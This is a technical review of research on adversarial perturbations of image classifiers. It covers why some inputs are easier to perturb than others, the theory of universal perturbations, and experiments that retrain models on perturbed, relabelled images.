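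One study concluded that a model's uncertainty is a poor stand-in for the distance to the decision boundary. A year later, Ngnawé and colleagues came to nearly the opposite conclusion. On 30 of their 32 networks, ranking images by the margin between the scores of the top two classes gave much the same order as ranking them by the smallest perturbation that changes the prediction, with Kendall correlations of 0.68 to 0.85. A correlation of 0.68 means that the margin puts about 84% of pairs of images in the right order. The other two networks had correlations of 0.28 and 0.43. Training a small network on 5,000 images with known distances to the boundary raised these to 0.57 and 0.62.

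The formula suggests how both findings can be true. The margin ranks images correctly if the gradient's norm doesn't vary enough between them to change the order. Robust training may well keep the variation that small, whereas Raina and Gales used undefended networks, in which images such as A and B may be common. Neither study compared the two kinds of network, so this is a guess. The two exceptions show that robust training doesn't always keep the variation small enough.

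### Input, attack or model?

If vulnerability depended only on the image, the same images would be easy to perturb under every attack on every model. This is close to true for attacks on image classifiers. Raina and Gales ranked images by the perturbation that each of several attacks needed, and the rankings correlated at 0.82 to 0.95 with the ranking from the fast gradient sign method. Results agree less closely for the two attacks on pedestrian detection. Xu and colleagues compared the hardest fifth of images under each attack and found overlaps of 71% and 80% on their two datasets, compared with 20% expected by chance.

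For text, there is almost no such agreement between attacks about which inputs are easy to perturb. Raina and Gales found rank correlations below 0.2 between Textfooler and BAE, another word-replacement attack. Their predictor, trained on Textfooler, did no better than confidence at finding the texts attackable by BAE. On film reviews, all three methods scored exactly 0.555, the score that flagging every review would give if 38% of them were attackable.

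Raina and Gales attribute the disagreement to the rules each attack follows. One attack is not allowed to change common function words, and another takes its synonyms from a different source, so each searches a different set of altered texts. Image attacks all search the same set of perturbations, those within a norm budget.

Some texts resist attack more than others. Four attacks on the language model BERT fooled it on 80.7%, 63.9%, 78.2% and 80.6% of the reviews it had classified correctly. All four attacks failed on 3.9% of reviews, about 13 times the roughly 0.3% expected if their failures were unrelated.

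How easily an input can be perturbed also depends on the model, even among models with similar accuracy. In *On the Extreme Variance of Certified Local Robustness Across Model Seeds*, Le and Cao (2026) trained ten networks to recognise handwritten digits. The networks differed only in the random seed, which sets the starting weights and other chance elements of training, and all reached about 99.5% accuracy. They then used a verification program to try to prove, for each of 100 test digits, that no perturbation within an ℓ∞ budget of 0.007 changes the output. The program found a proof for an average of 54.3% of the digits, with a standard deviation of 28.9 percentage points between networks.

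Most of that spread could arise because, for many digits, the smallest perturbation that fools the network is close to 0.007. The average share of digits with a proof fell from 81.6% at a budget of 0.006 to 22.3% at 0.008. A seed that made every digit's smallest perturbation 15% larger could therefore raise the share at 0.007 by tens of points without changing which digits are easiest to perturb. Networks that did well on the first 50 digits also did well on the other 50, with a correlation of at least 0.966, which supports this explanation. On a second task, recognising frost in images of Mars, the correlation was as low as 0.311, so there the seed may also have changed which images were vulnerable. A missing proof doesn't mean that an attack exists, because the program stopped after five minutes per image.

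In *Attack-Centric Approach for Evaluating Transferability of Adversarial Samples in Machine Learning Models*, Idika and Akturk (2021) ran 40 attacks on 500 CIFAR-10 images, computing perturbations on each of three networks and testing them on all three. Some images were vulnerable to almost every attack, some to almost none, and some to many attacks on only one of the networks. The networks misclassified 23 images in every combination of attack and network. This is weaker evidence than it seems, because the 23 may include images that all three networks got wrong without any attack. The images were selected to give 50 per class, and the networks' accuracy on unperturbed test images was only 67%, 76% and 86%.

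### Target classes and image resolution

An untargeted attack only has to reach the closest wrong class, so the smallest targeted perturbation is at least as large as the smallest untargeted one. Its size also depends on which class is the target. Malekzadeh Goradel, Pancino and colleagues (2026) measured these differences at different image resolutions in *The Role of Input Dimensionality in the Emergence and Targeted Control*.

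They shrank the same photographs to widths of 64, 128, 256 and 400 pixels and trained 16 networks, some with defences, at each resolution. They did this for three datasets: vegetable seeds (VegSeed), food (Food-30), and AI-generated pictures that the network must trace to one of ten image generators (ResynthDB). Their version of PGD stops as soon as it succeeds, which gives an estimate of r for each image. They report one figure from the cumulative curve, the perturbation size at which 90% of attacks succeed.

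The table gives this size for the most robust network in each case. Each size is a typical change per colour value, in levels out of 255, calculated from the reported mean squared error.

| Dataset and width | Untargeted | Targeted, average over classes | Targeted, hardest class |
|---|---|---|---|
| VegSeed, 64 | 6.6 | 12.9 | 16.5 |
| VegSeed, 400 | 1.7 | 2.5 | 3.0 |
| Food-30, 64 | 4.5 | 8.5 | 10.6 |
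| Food-30, 400 | 1.9 | 3.1 | 4.0 |
| ResynthDB, 64 | 2.2 | 4.0 | 5.5 |
| ResynthDB, 400 | 0.5 | 0.9 | 1.2 |

An attack aimed at a particular wrong class needs a perturbation 1.5 to 2 times as large on average as one that accepts any wrong class, and 1.8 to 2.6 times as large for the hardest target class. With a fixed limit on perturbation size, an attack can therefore succeed on nearly every image for one target and fail on many for another. Malekzadeh Goradel and colleagues also attacked every pair of original and target class. They found no pair for which the attack was practically impossible, but they published no figures for individual pairs, so it is unclear how much an image's original class matters.

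They conclude that adversarial perturbations become easier to construct as resolution rises. The change per colour value does fall in every column, but the total ℓ2 norm rises because a 400-pixel image has 39 times as many values as a 64-pixel one. For untargeted attacks, the norm rises from 2.9 to 4.6 on VegSeed, from 2.0 to 5.2 on Food-30 and from 0.9 to 1.3 on ResynthDB. These increases are smaller than the 6.25-fold increase from enlarging a 64-pixel perturbation to 400 pixels, so the larger images are still easier to perturb than enlargement alone would explain. The comparison is imperfect because the most robust network at 64 pixels is not always the most robust at 400. However, the trend also holds on Food-30, where the most robust network has the same design and defence throughout.

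The study also proves that the extra perturbation needed to target a specific class becomes negligible as the number of colour values grows, provided that the images of each class are spread out smoothly enough. Its measurements indicate that real images are too tightly packed for this kind of theorem to be useful for them. The ratio of targeted to untargeted perturbation size fell as resolution increased on VegSeed and Food-30, but on ResynthDB it was slightly higher at 400 pixels than at 64.

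## Why one direction does not suit every input

An attacker who can choose a perturbation's direction for each image succeeds easily when the margin is small and the gradient is steep. A universal perturbation has the same direction for every image, so its success also depends on how well that direction suits each image.

To first order, a perturbation δ changes the label of image x when it lowers the margin g(x) by at least the whole of its starting value:

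$$-\nabla g(x)\cdot\delta \;\ge\; g(x)$$

Under an ℓ2 budget, dividing both sides by the norm of the gradient gives

$$\|\delta\|_2 \; a(x,\delta) \;\ge\; r(x)$$

Here r(x) is the size of the smallest successful perturbation, estimated as the margin divided by the norm of its gradient. The alignment a(x, δ) is the cosine of the angle between δ and the direction in which the margin falls fastest. It is 1 if δ points in that direction, 0 if δ is perpendicular to it, and negative if δ raises the margin. A perturbation made for a single input can always have an alignment of 1, but a universal perturbation's alignment varies from image to image.

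A universal perturbation can work with a small alignment. Moosavi-Dezfooli and colleagues estimate that r(x) is about 50 for most ImageNet images, so a universal perturbation with an ℓ2 norm of 2,000 needs an alignment of only about 1/40 with a typical image, or an angle of nearly 89 degrees. Random noise typically has an alignment of about 1/390, which is as likely to be negative as positive. On one photograph of a cat, Radji needed an ℓ2 norm of 2,000 with a universal perturbation and 8,000 with random noise. To first order, the universal perturbation's alignment with that image was therefore four times that of the noise. The hard part is finding one direction that has a small positive alignment with nearly every image.

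### Images that need opposite directions

The two-class linear classifier is the simplest case in which no single direction fools the model on every input. Suppose each image has two colour values, the weights are w = (3, 4), and the model predicts "cat" when the score w · x + b is positive and "dog" otherwise. A cat with a score of 2 and a dog with a score of −2 both have a margin of 2. Since w has norm 5, the smallest perturbation that moves either image to the decision boundary has norm 2/5 = 0.4, but it points along −w for the cat and along w for the dog.

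With an ℓ2 budget of 0.5, the attacker can add δ = (−0.3, −0.4) to every image, which lowers every score by 2.5. The cat's score falls from 2 to −0.5, which changes its label, but the dog's falls from −2 to −4.5, so it is still classified as a dog, with higher confidence. The alignment is 1 with every cat and −1 with every dog, and reversing δ swaps these values.

Suppose that the model correctly classifies equal numbers of cats and dogs, all with margins below 2.5. Per-input attacks then fool it on every image. An untargeted universal perturbation fools it on at most half of the images, whatever its budget, and a universal perturbation aimed at "dog" fools it on every cat.

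*Analysis of universal adversarial perturbations* (Moosavi-Dezfooli, Fawzi and colleagues, 2017) therefore distinguishes a universal vector, which the attacker adds unchanged, from a universal direction, whose sign the attacker may reverse for each image. In this example, a universal direction fools the model on every image. The distinction matters because some theorems about universal perturbations cover only directions.

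### Images that need perpendicular directions

Suppose images P and Q each have a margin of 1. P's margin falls by 2 for each unit added to the first colour value and doesn't depend on the second. Q's margin falls by 2 for each unit added to the second and doesn't depend on the first. As vectors, these rates are (2, 0) and (0, 2). With an ℓ2 budget of 0.6, per-input attacks succeed on both images, since each needs a norm of only 0.5. The table shows the results of applying the same perturbation to both images.

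| Shared perturbation | ℓ2 norm | P's margin | Q's margin | Model fooled on |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| (0.6, 0) | 0.60 | −0.20 | 1.00 | P |
| (0, 0.6) | 0.60 | 1.00 | −0.20 | Q |
| (0.424, 0.424) | 0.60 | 0.15 | 0.15 | neither |
| (0.5, 0.5) | 0.71 | 0 | 0 | both, just |

A shared perturbation needs a norm of 0.71 to fool the model on both images. This exceeds the budget, so a perturbation within the budget can fool the model on only one of them.

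An attacker who minimises the average loss may not fool even one of the images. With only two classes, the average cross-entropy towards the wrong class is 0.96 for the perturbation (0.6, 0) and 0.77 for (0.424, 0.424). The attacker would choose the second because its loss is lower, but it fools neither image. A universal attack can therefore fail because of the loss it minimises, as well as because the images need different directions.

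The norm a shared perturbation needs increases with the angle between the two images' best directions. If each image alone needs a norm of 0.5, a shared perturbation needs 0.58 when the directions are 60 degrees apart, 0.71 at 90 degrees and 1.0 at 120 degrees. At 180 degrees, as with the cats and dogs, no norm is enough.

With k images whose gradients are all perpendicular to one another, the shared perturbation needs a component of size r along each of the k directions. Its norm is then

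$$\sqrt{r^2 + r^2 + \dots + r^2} \;=\; r\sqrt{k}$$

If images have perpendicular gradients and the same r, a perturbation of norm ε can succeed on at most (ε/r)² of them. For CaffeNet, ε is about 40 times the typical r, so the limit is about 1,600 images, or 3% of the 50,000 in the validation set. The universal perturbation fools the network on 85%, which is far too many for this model to explain, even allowing for variation in r and the 10% that random noise fools. Either many images share directions, or their labels change for reasons that the gradient at the image doesn't capture.

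Under an ℓ∞ budget, two inputs with perpendicular gradients can share a perturbation no larger than each requires alone. For P and Q, that perturbation is (0.5, 0.5), which has an ℓ∞ norm of 0.5. Two images conflict only when they require opposite changes to the same colour value. Suppose that three images have gradients of equal size at every colour value but with random signs. The best shared perturbation moves each value in the direction that most of the images require. For any one image, it moves three quarters of the values the right way and a quarter the wrong way, so it lowers the margin half as fast as a perturbation made for that image alone. With many such images, the required norm again grows in proportion to √k.

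### Directions that many images share

Moosavi-Dezfooli and colleagues tested how much real images have in common by computing the smallest successful perturbation for many images on CaffeNet. Each of these perturbations is perpendicular to the decision boundary at the point where it meets it, so it gives the boundary's normal there. They calculated the singular values of the set of normals, which measure how strongly the normals concentrate along a series of perpendicular directions. These values decline slowly for random vectors but fell quickly for CaffeNet, so a small number of directions accounts for much of the set.

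Next they drew a random vector of norm 2,000 from the space spanned by the 100 strongest directions. Adding it changed the label of 38% of new images, compared with 10% for a random vector from the full space of about 150,000 dimensions. The universal perturbation's higher rate of 85% is unsurprising, because the universal attack searches for a good direction instead of drawing one at random.

The 2017 analysis turns this observation into a theorem. It takes r = 1 for every image and makes two assumptions:

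- The normals lie almost entirely in a subspace of m dimensions. More precisely, the part of each unit normal inside the subspace has length at least 1 − ξ.
- Near each image, the boundary is flat enough that any perturbation crossing its flat approximation changes the label, at least for one choice of sign.

For any failure rate η, there is then a universal direction that succeeds on at least 1 − η of the images, with a norm of at most

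$$\frac{\sqrt{e\,m}}{\eta\,(1-\xi)}$$

where e ≈ 2.718. The proof draws a random vector from the subspace. Its component along any particular normal is typically 1/√m of its length, so a norm of order √m is enough for most images. At least one vector must do as well as the average.

With m = 100, ξ = 0 and η = 0.2, the bound is 82 times the smallest per-input perturbation, which is larger than the universal perturbation used on CaffeNet. For a linear classifier with L classes, m is at most L − 1, because each normal is the difference between two classes' weight vectors. The normals of deep networks typically span more dimensions than there are classes. Moosavi-Dezfooli and colleagues conclude that the flat model's bound is too weak to explain how vulnerable these networks are. The model also covers only universal directions, so it doesn't resolve the conflict between cats and dogs.

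Dohmatob, Guo and Goibert (2022), in *Origins of Low-dimensional Adversarial Perturbations*, allow r to vary between images. They study two-class models and an attacker who must stay within a chosen subspace, and they measure alignment by the length of the part of each image's unit gradient that lies inside it. For smoothly varying gradients and a small enough budget, the attack's success rate is at least

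- the share of images with r(x) ≤ αε/2,
- minus the share whose alignment is below α,
- minus the share whose gradient is weaker than a set minimum.

If the attacker's target region is convex and no image has an alignment above α, the success rate is also at most the share of images with r(x) ≤ αε. These bounds closely follow the first-order condition at the start of the section, which implies that an image should resist if r(x) is large or its alignment is small.

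The same work shows how to choose a good subspace from the eigenvectors of the covariance matrix of the gradient directions. If the k largest eigenvalues sum to s, then for any α below √s, the share of images with an alignment below α is at most (1 − s)/(1 − α²). For example, if s is 0.6, at most 44% of images have an alignment below 0.3.

Dohmatob and colleagues computed the leading eigenvector from 1,000 examples and tested it on others. They used small networks on simulated data and one that distinguishes handwritten zeros from eights. The success rate over each whole test set rose quickly as larger perturbations were allowed, and it stayed above the predicted minimum. They don't report whether the attack failed on the poorly aligned inputs in particular. Their definition of success also lets the attacker choose the perturbation's sign and length for each input, which a universal perturbation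 doesn't allow.

Researchers also use shared gradient directions outside image classification. *On the Fragility of AI-Based Channel Decoders under Small Channel Perturbations* (2026) attacks neural networks that recover messages from noisy transmissions. One of its universal attacks computes a direction from the second-moment matrix of the gradients, then chooses a step length along it. Changing the sign of any gradient leaves the matrix the same, so the matrix can identify a direction to which many inputs are sensitive without showing whether the attack should move them all the same way along it.

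### Boundaries that bend around many images

Curvature can remove the conflict over sign. Suppose that P and Q have a third colour value, and that changing it by t in either direction lowers both margins by 3t². The gradient along this value is zero at both images, so a perturbation along it has zero alignment with each. Yet (0, 0, 0.58) and (0, 0, −0.58) each lower both margins from 1 to just below zero. Both perturbations are within the budget of 0.6, which was too small for any shared perturbation of the first two values to fool both images.

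A boundary that bends around an image in this way is positively curved. The second theorem in the 2017 analysis assumes a subspace of m dimensions in which the boundary near almost every image has a curvature of at least κ along all but a share β of directions. It again takes r = 1, but doesn't restrict where the normals point. A single vector, with no change of sign between images, then succeeds on at least 1 − η − β of them, with a norm of at most

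$$\frac{1}{\kappa}\sqrt{\frac{2\ln(2/\eta)}{m}} \;+\; \frac{1}{\sqrt{\kappa}}$$

For m = 100 and η = 0.1, this bound is 5.6 times the smallest per-input perturbation if κ is 0.1, and 34 times if κ is 0.01. A larger shared subspace lowers this bound but raises the bound for flat boundaries. It lowers this one because a random vector from a larger subspace has a smaller component pointing directly away from the boundary, which leaves less for the curvature to offset.

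Moosavi-Dezfooli and colleagues tested the idea on LeNet, a small network, with CIFAR-10. They averaged the boundary's curvature around 100 training images and kept the most strongly curved directions. Random vectors from the subspace spanned by these directions changed the labels of nearly 85% of validation images, at a fifth of the norm that random noise needs to fool the network on most images. The original universal algorithm needed at least 2,000 images to reach a comparable rate. Random vectors from the subspace of normals had lower success rates.

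A random vector v is as likely to be drawn as its opposite, −v. An average success rate of 85% therefore means that both v and −v work for at least about 70% of images. This is impossible with two classes and a flat boundary. With ten classes, it could happen without curvature if v pushed an image across one flat boundary and −v pushed it across another.

Jetley, Lord and Torr (2018) found evidence against that explanation in *With Friends Like These, Who Needs Adversaries?* They followed networks' class scores along the most positively curved directions, and moving far enough either way typically made the same class score highest. If the boundaries were flat, reversing a direction that raised a class's score relative to the others would lower it.

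Curvature and shared gradients may not be separate explanations. Jetley and colleagues found that scores also change steeply along the curved directions over a fairly large interval. They then replaced the curved directions with the main directions of DeepFool perturbations, which depend only on gradients. The network's accuracy on images reduced to these directions followed much the same pattern. But the 2017 experiments found a difference between random vectors from the two subspaces, which Jetley and colleagues didn't test.

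The review *Optimism in the Face of Adversity* (2020) reports that most of the squared norm of universal perturbations lies in the shared directions of high curvature. It also cautions that curved boundaries are not generally easier to attack than flat ones. Curvature helps a universal attack only if it brings the boundary closer to many images along the same direction.

In the most extreme case, a class's region surrounds its images on every side. Dohmatob and colleagues prove that if the region is a ball and the inputs are spread evenly through it, almost any fixed vector with a norm of a few times R/√d moves nearly all of them out, where R is the ball's radius and d the number of dimensions. If this held for ImageNet classifiers, with R set to a typical image norm of 50,000, random noise of norm 2,000 would change nearly every label. On CaffeNet it changes 10%, so real images are evidently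 not spread evenly through such regions.

If curvature explains why universal perturbations succeed, they should fail on images near which the decision boundary is flat or bends away in the direction of the perturbation. Moosavi-Dezfooli and colleagues measured curvature on 1,000 validation images and success rates on the validation set, but they don't report whether the perturbations failed on the images with the least curvature.

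### A few labels attract most images

An untargeted universal perturbation fails on far fewer than half of ImageNet images, although the linear example suggests it should fail on about half. The number of classes explains much of the difference. A perturbation that pushes every image towards one class can't change the label of images that the model already assigns to that class. These make up half of the images if there are two equally common classes, but only 0.1% if there are 1,000.

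Untargeted universal perturbations seem to push most images towards a few dominant labels. Moosavi-Dezfooli and colleagues drew a graph of GoogLeNet's labels, with an arrow from one class to another if the perturbation moved most images of the first class into the second. The graph split into separate groups, and within each group most arrows led to a single class. Park and colleagues likewise note that these perturbations generally push most images towards one common target. The dominant labels emerge as the algorithm searches for any change of label, without the attacker choosing them.

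Moosavi-Dezfooli and colleagues hypothesise that dominant labels occupy large regions of the space of possible images, but they did not test this. A class could also become dominant because one direction raises its score on nearly every image, whatever the size of its region.

Either way, images that already have a dominant label should keep it. Images for which the dominant label's score starts far below the top score should also keep their original labels. We can't use the graph to test the second prediction because it records only what happens to most of a class. An arrow looks the same whether the perturbation changes the labels of 51% or 99% of the images, and it doesn't show which images kept theirs.

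### The perturbation as a feature and the image as noise

*Understanding Adversarial Examples from the Mutual Influence of Images and Perturbations* (Zhang, Benz and colleagues, 2020) examines all of a network's class scores, not only the highest. The researchers ran VGG-19 on an image alone, a perturbation alone and the two added together, then measured how strongly the scores for the sum correlated with the scores for each part.

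The method was first checked on 1,000 pairs of ordinary images, with the two images in each pair added together. In 445 cases, the network gave the sum the label of one of the two images. In 96% of those cases, that image's scores correlated more strongly with the sum's scores than the other image's did.

They then added a universal perturbation aimed at "sea lion" to a photograph. The scores for the sum resembled those for the perturbation alone and had almost no correlation with those for the photograph. With an untargeted universal perturbation, the sum's scores also resembled the perturbation's more than the photograph's, but by a smaller margin. With a per-input perturbation aimed at "sea lion", the sum's scores still resembled the photograph's, even though the label had changed. Zhang and colleagues conclude that a universal perturbation contains features of its own and the image acts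 like background noise to it, whereas a per-input perturbation forms the target's features only in combination with its image.

The main comparison uses one randomly chosen photograph, and a supplement covers more images, targets and networks. A second experiment gives broader support, because if images act only as background, the attacker shouldn't need images from the classifier's own dataset. Zhang and colleagues used images from ImageNet and three other photo collections to compute targeted perturbations against GoogLeNet, then tested all the perturbations on ImageNet. The average success rate over eight target classes was 59.9% with ImageNet images and between 58.9% and 60.0% with the others. Plain white images and random noise gave worse results, so the background has to resemble natural photographs in some way.

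Park and colleagues shifted perturbations sideways and up or down before adding them to 256 images. The success rate of per-input perturbations aimed at "bird" fell to chance, 10%, once they moved by more than eight pixels, while universal perturbations kept some of their effect after larger shifts. A per-input perturbation has to match its image's gradient pixel by pixel, whereas a universal one apparently contains a pattern that the network detects in many positions. Park and colleagues also tested random patches of universal perturbations separately, and the most effective patches were those that people could most easily identify with the target class.

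But universal perturbations don't dominate every image. The "sea lion" perturbations made VGG-16 label 82.8% of images "sea lion", but AlexNet only 49.4%. AlexNet misclassified 90.5% of the perturbed images, so about 41% received a wrong label other than "sea lion". Some of those would have been misclassified without any attack. In the others, the perturbation disrupted the image's features without making the target's features dominate.

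If this account is right, the attack fails on an image when the image's own features remain stronger than the perturbation's. The correlations that predicted which of two ordinary images would determine the label could also be used to test this, but Zhang and colleagues' main analysis doesn't compare images on which the attack succeeded with those on which it failed.

### Evidence from individual images

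The closest thing to an image-by-image test is a set of curves from Jetley and colleagues. They took a network trained on CIFAR-10 and a direction associated with the class "frog", then plotted the "frog" score of many randomly chosen images as they moved each one along that direction. The curves had nearly the same shape for most images and differed mainly in height. The score was therefore roughly a sum of two parts:

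$$\text{score}(x) \;\approx\; G(\text{component of } x \text{ along the direction}) \;+\; H(\text{the rest of } x)$$

A perturbation that changes two images' scores equally can still fool the classifier on only one of them, because the images start with different margins. Suppose a perturbation raises the "frog" score by 6 on every image and leaves the other scores alone. It succeeds on an image where "frog" starts 5 points behind the leading class and fails on one where "frog" starts 7 points behind.

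We can't infer from this result how much alignment varies for universal perturbations in general, because Jetley and colleagues deliberately selected directions that many images share. The result also concerns the score of one class, whereas a label depends on the difference between two classes' scores. Jetley and colleagues report what fraction of images moved into the target class, but not whether the starting gap predicted which images moved.

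Their result also fits poorly with the idea that the image acts as noise. If the scores simply add, an image's original scores should help predict whether it resists the perturbation, but they should matter much less if the perturbation nearly erases the image's influence, as in Zhang and colleagues' "sea lion" example. The two studies used different networks, datasets and perturbations, so both results could hold for their own cases.

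Some failures to fool an image also depend on the particular perturbation. *Improving Generalization of Universal Adversarial Perturbation via Dynamic Maximin Optimization* varies both the images and the model's parameters during optimisation, and raises the fooling rate by an average of 12.1% over the best earlier method when both use 500 images. So at least some images that the earlier perturbations did not fool must be vulnerable to better ones.

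Comparing several perturbations for the same network could distinguish these images from those that resist any shared direction. Moosavi-Dezfooli and colleagues computed five perturbations for GoogLeNet by shuffling the base set, and no two had a cosine similarity above 0.1. Park and colleagues doubt that such low similarity means the perturbations contain different features, because the ones they generated for the same target looked much alike. Neither group reports whether different perturbations fail on the same images.

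## Training sets labelled with the attack's target

People can often recognise the target class in a universal perturbation, while per-input perturbations look like noise, but this doesn't show which kind contains more of what a model needs to recognise real birds and trucks. One way to find out is to train a new model on perturbed images labelled with the attack's target, then test it on ordinary photographs. Ilyas and colleagues introduced this method for per-input perturbations. Park and colleagues adapted it to universal perturbations, making several changes because these fail on many images.

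### Perturb, relabel and retrain

The original procedure has six steps:

1. Train an ordinary classifier on the original training set. This is the source model.
2. For each training image x with correct label y, pick a target class t.
3. Use projected gradient descent to search for the perturbation within the budget that gives the lowest source-model loss for t.
4. Store the perturbed image with the label t and discard y.
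5. Train a new classifier from scratch on the stored images.
6. Measure the new classifier's accuracy on the original test set, with unperturbed images and correct labels.

Ilyas and colleagues used CIFAR-10 and a restricted version of ImageNet, which groups some ImageNet classes into nine broad ones such as "dog", "fish" and "insect". The ℓ2 budget was 0.5 for CIFAR-10 and 3 for restricted ImageNet. At the usual image sizes, each budget allows an average change of about 2 levels out of 255 per colour value. The attack took 100 steps of length 0.1, so it could reach the edge of the budget after 5 steps on CIFAR-10 and 30 on restricted ImageNet, then use the remaining steps to improve the direction.

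In such a dataset, only the perturbation connects a photograph of a cat to the label "ship". If the new classifier nevertheless recognises real ships, it must have learned something about ships from the perturbations.

### Random targets and fixed targets

Ilyas and colleagues chose the targets in two ways. In one version, they drew t at random from all the classes, including the correct one, so about a tenth of the CIFAR-10 images keep their correct label. This makes an image's original class useless for predicting its new label. Cats, for example, make up about a tenth of the images under every label, including "cat". If the draw had excluded the correct class, a model could have learned that images with cat shapes are never labelled "cat".

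In the other version, t is always the next class in the list, and the last class wraps around to the first. In CIFAR-10's order, every bird gets the label "cat", every cat the label "deer" and every truck the label "airplane". An object's shape now predicts the training label perfectly, but a model that learns this rule will be wrong on every test image. A model that learns from the perturbations instead will tend to be right. Robust features such as shape are therefore misleading in this version, whereas they are nearly useless when the targets are random.

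The table shows the new classifiers' accuracy on the original test sets.

| Training set | CIFAR-10 | Restricted ImageNet |
|---|---|---|
| Original images and labels | 95.3% | 96.6% |
| Perturbed, random targets | 63.3% | 87.9% |
| Perturbed, fixed targets | 43.7% | 64.4% |

Guessing would give 10% on CIFAR-10, so the new classifier learned a great deal from both relabelled sets. Restricted ImageNet is harder to interpret because its classes are very unequal. "Dog" combines 118 of the 203 original ImageNet classes, and "frog" only three. Unless Ilyas and colleagues rebalanced the test set, a classifier that always predicted "dog" would score 58%. The 64.4% is still meaningful, because nothing in the relabelled training set favours "dog". With fixed targets, the most common training label is the class after "dog". But accuracy on restricted ImageNet mostly reflects performance on dogs, so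 we can't conclude that the method works better there than on CIFAR-10.

Ilyas and colleagues conclude that non-robust features are enough for a classifier to generalise to normal images. The fixed-target result is the stronger evidence for this, although its accuracies are lower. With random targets, a small perturbation can give robust features a slight correlation with the new label, as Ilyas and colleagues acknowledge in their reply to *Robust Feature Leakage*, a comment by Gabriel Goh. With fixed targets, the robust features still indicate the original class, so they can't help the classifier generalise. *Learning from Incorrectly Labeled Data* (Wallace, 2019) offers a rival explanation that doesn't depend on features in the perturbations. It reports a model that generalises after training on unmodified images with entirely wrong labels.

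Crawford, Khanna and colleagues (2026) repeated both CIFAR-10 experiments in *Adversarial Samples Are Not Created Equal* and reproduced the basic finding, with accuracies of 62.0% for random targets and 33.4% for fixed ones. The first figure is close to the original, but the second is 10 points lower, so the version with fixed targets may be more sensitive to the details of the attack or the training. Ilyas and colleagues also tested their own classifiers on CIFAR-10.1, a newer collection of test images for the same ten classes, and got 55% for random targets and 44% for fixed ones, so the results probably don't depend on peculiarities of the standard test set.

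Researchers still use the method. *Useful nonrobust features are ubiquitous in biomedical images* (2026) applies the version with random targets to medical datasets, where even a radiologist would think the images were unchanged and the labels wrong.

### Aiming at an image instead of a class

Ilyas and colleagues built another relabelled dataset in which the target is a particular image. They took a starting image and a target image from the training set, then changed the starting image until its activations in the source model's last layer before the output matched those of the target image. They gave the changed image the target image's label. A new classifier trained on these images reached 87.7% accuracy on the CIFAR-10 test set, and Crawford and colleagues got 81.5% when they repeated the experiment.

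This is far above the 63.3% for random target classes. A plausible reason is that the activations for a particular bird contain more detail than the instruction "make the score for 'bird' high", so the perturbations are more varied and look more like real birds to the model. But the experiments also differ in how much the images could change. Activation matching took 1,000 steps instead of 100, and its only stated limit is that colour values stay within the valid range.

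The new classifier's accuracy also depends on the starting images. When Ilyas and colleagues started from random noise instead of photographs, accuracy fell to 45.6%. They suggest that the training images made from noise differ too much from the photographs in the test set.

### Failed attacks in the per-input datasets

Step 4 of the procedure does not check whether the attack worked. Ilyas and colleagues' pseudocode stores every perturbed image under its target label t, whatever the source model predicts. They write that the source model strongly classifies every such image as t, which would make a check unnecessary.

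This is probably close to true for CIFAR-10. At the same ℓ2 budget of 0.5, an untargeted attack reduced an ordinary classifier's accuracy to 0.0%, and an attack with half that budget reduced it to 4.5%. Targeted attacks need larger perturbations than untargeted ones, so a few may have failed, but many can't have unless some targets were much harder to reach than others.

In a variant of the experiment, Ilyas and colleagues replaced the source model with one trained to resist perturbations of the same size, and most of the attacks failed. This model still classified 70.9% of CIFAR-10 test images correctly under an untargeted attack, so an attack aimed at a wrong class must fail on at least that share of them. The failure rate on the training images was presumably similar or higher, yet the dataset contains every image under its target label.

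The next table shows the accuracy of new classifiers trained on the resulting datasets. For fixed targets, it also shows how often the classifier labelled a test image as the next class in the list, as it would if it had learned only from shape.

| Source model | Random targets, correct | Fixed targets, correct | Fixed targets, next class |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 63.3% | 43.7% | 16.2% |
| Robustly trained | 25.2% | 5.8% | 65.5% |

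With the robustly trained source model and fixed targets, the new classifier gave nearly two thirds of test images the class after the correct one, labelling birds "cat" and cats "deer". The perturbations contained too little of the target class to outweigh the shapes of the original objects, so the classifier learned to match those shapes to the wrong labels.

Shape also had some influence when the source model was ordinary. The new classifier assigned 16.2% of test images to the next class, compared with the 6.3% expected if its errors had been spread evenly over the nine wrong classes. The classifier therefore learned from both the perturbations and the shapes, but the perturbations had the greater effect.

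### Rebuilding the dataset with universal perturbations

Park and colleagues wanted to compare how much a model can learn from the two kinds of perturbation. For the per-input dataset, they used the version with random targets. They couldn't simply substitute universal perturbations in step 3, so they made four changes.

Computing a universal perturbation from a base set of 256 images with 100 passes takes up to 25,600 gradients, compared with ten for a per-input perturbation. Computing a separate universal perturbation for each training image would be too slow, so Park and colleagues computed one for each batch and added it to every image in the batch.

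The dataset then contains far fewer distinct perturbations than images, which could make it less useful for training. Park and colleagues tested this by using more universal perturbations, but accuracy rose only marginally. This test isn't decisive, because universal perturbations for the same target look much alike even when the attacker starts from different random points. They therefore tried to make the perturbations more varied. Adding a penalty that pushed the perturbations' internal representations apart mostly rearranged the same patterns. Targeting subclasses worked better, and perturbations for different kinds of bird had distinct outlines and colours. But the greater visual variety also did little to improve the new model's accuracy.

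Park and colleagues kept an image only if the source model assigned its perturbed version to the target class t. Without this step, many images in the dataset would have a label that matched neither what they show nor what the source model predicts, much as in the experiment with the robustly trained source model.

Discarding the failures makes the universal dataset smaller, and a model usually learns less from fewer images. Park and colleagues therefore reduced the per-input dataset to the same size. They don't report how many images remained.

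**Balanced labels.** Random targets make the original label independent of the new one, but discarding the images on which the attack fails can undo this. Suppose a universal perturbation aimed at "bird" succeeds on half of the images that don't show birds, and the model still classifies all the perturbed birds as birds. Out of 1,000 images, with 100 from each class, 450 images of other classes and all 100 birds remain. Birds now make up 18% of the images labelled "bird", up from 10%, so a new model could learn what birds look like from correctly labelled photographs.

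Differences between the other classes cause a similar problem. If the perturbation works on 80% of airplanes but only 30% of dogs, the images labelled "bird" will contain many more airplanes than dogs. A model could then learn to associate wings and open sky with the label, which might raise its accuracy on real birds for reasons unrelated to the perturbation.

Park and colleagues therefore made the original and new labels uniform and independent, so that every original class is equally common under every new label. They don't explain how they did this. The simplest way would be to discard images from the larger groups until all the groups were equal, but the group on which the attack fails most often would then limit the size of the dataset. In the example, 30 dogs would remain, so the builder could keep only 30 images from each class, or 300 of the original 1,000.

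### What a new model learns from each kind

Park and colleagues trained new ResNet-18 networks on both kinds of dataset and tested them on unperturbed images. Both datasets have ten classes of equal size, so random guessing gives 10% accuracy.

| Source dataset | Budget | Per-input | Universal |
|---|---|---|---|
| ImageNet subset | ℓ2, 6.0 | 74.5% | 23.2% |
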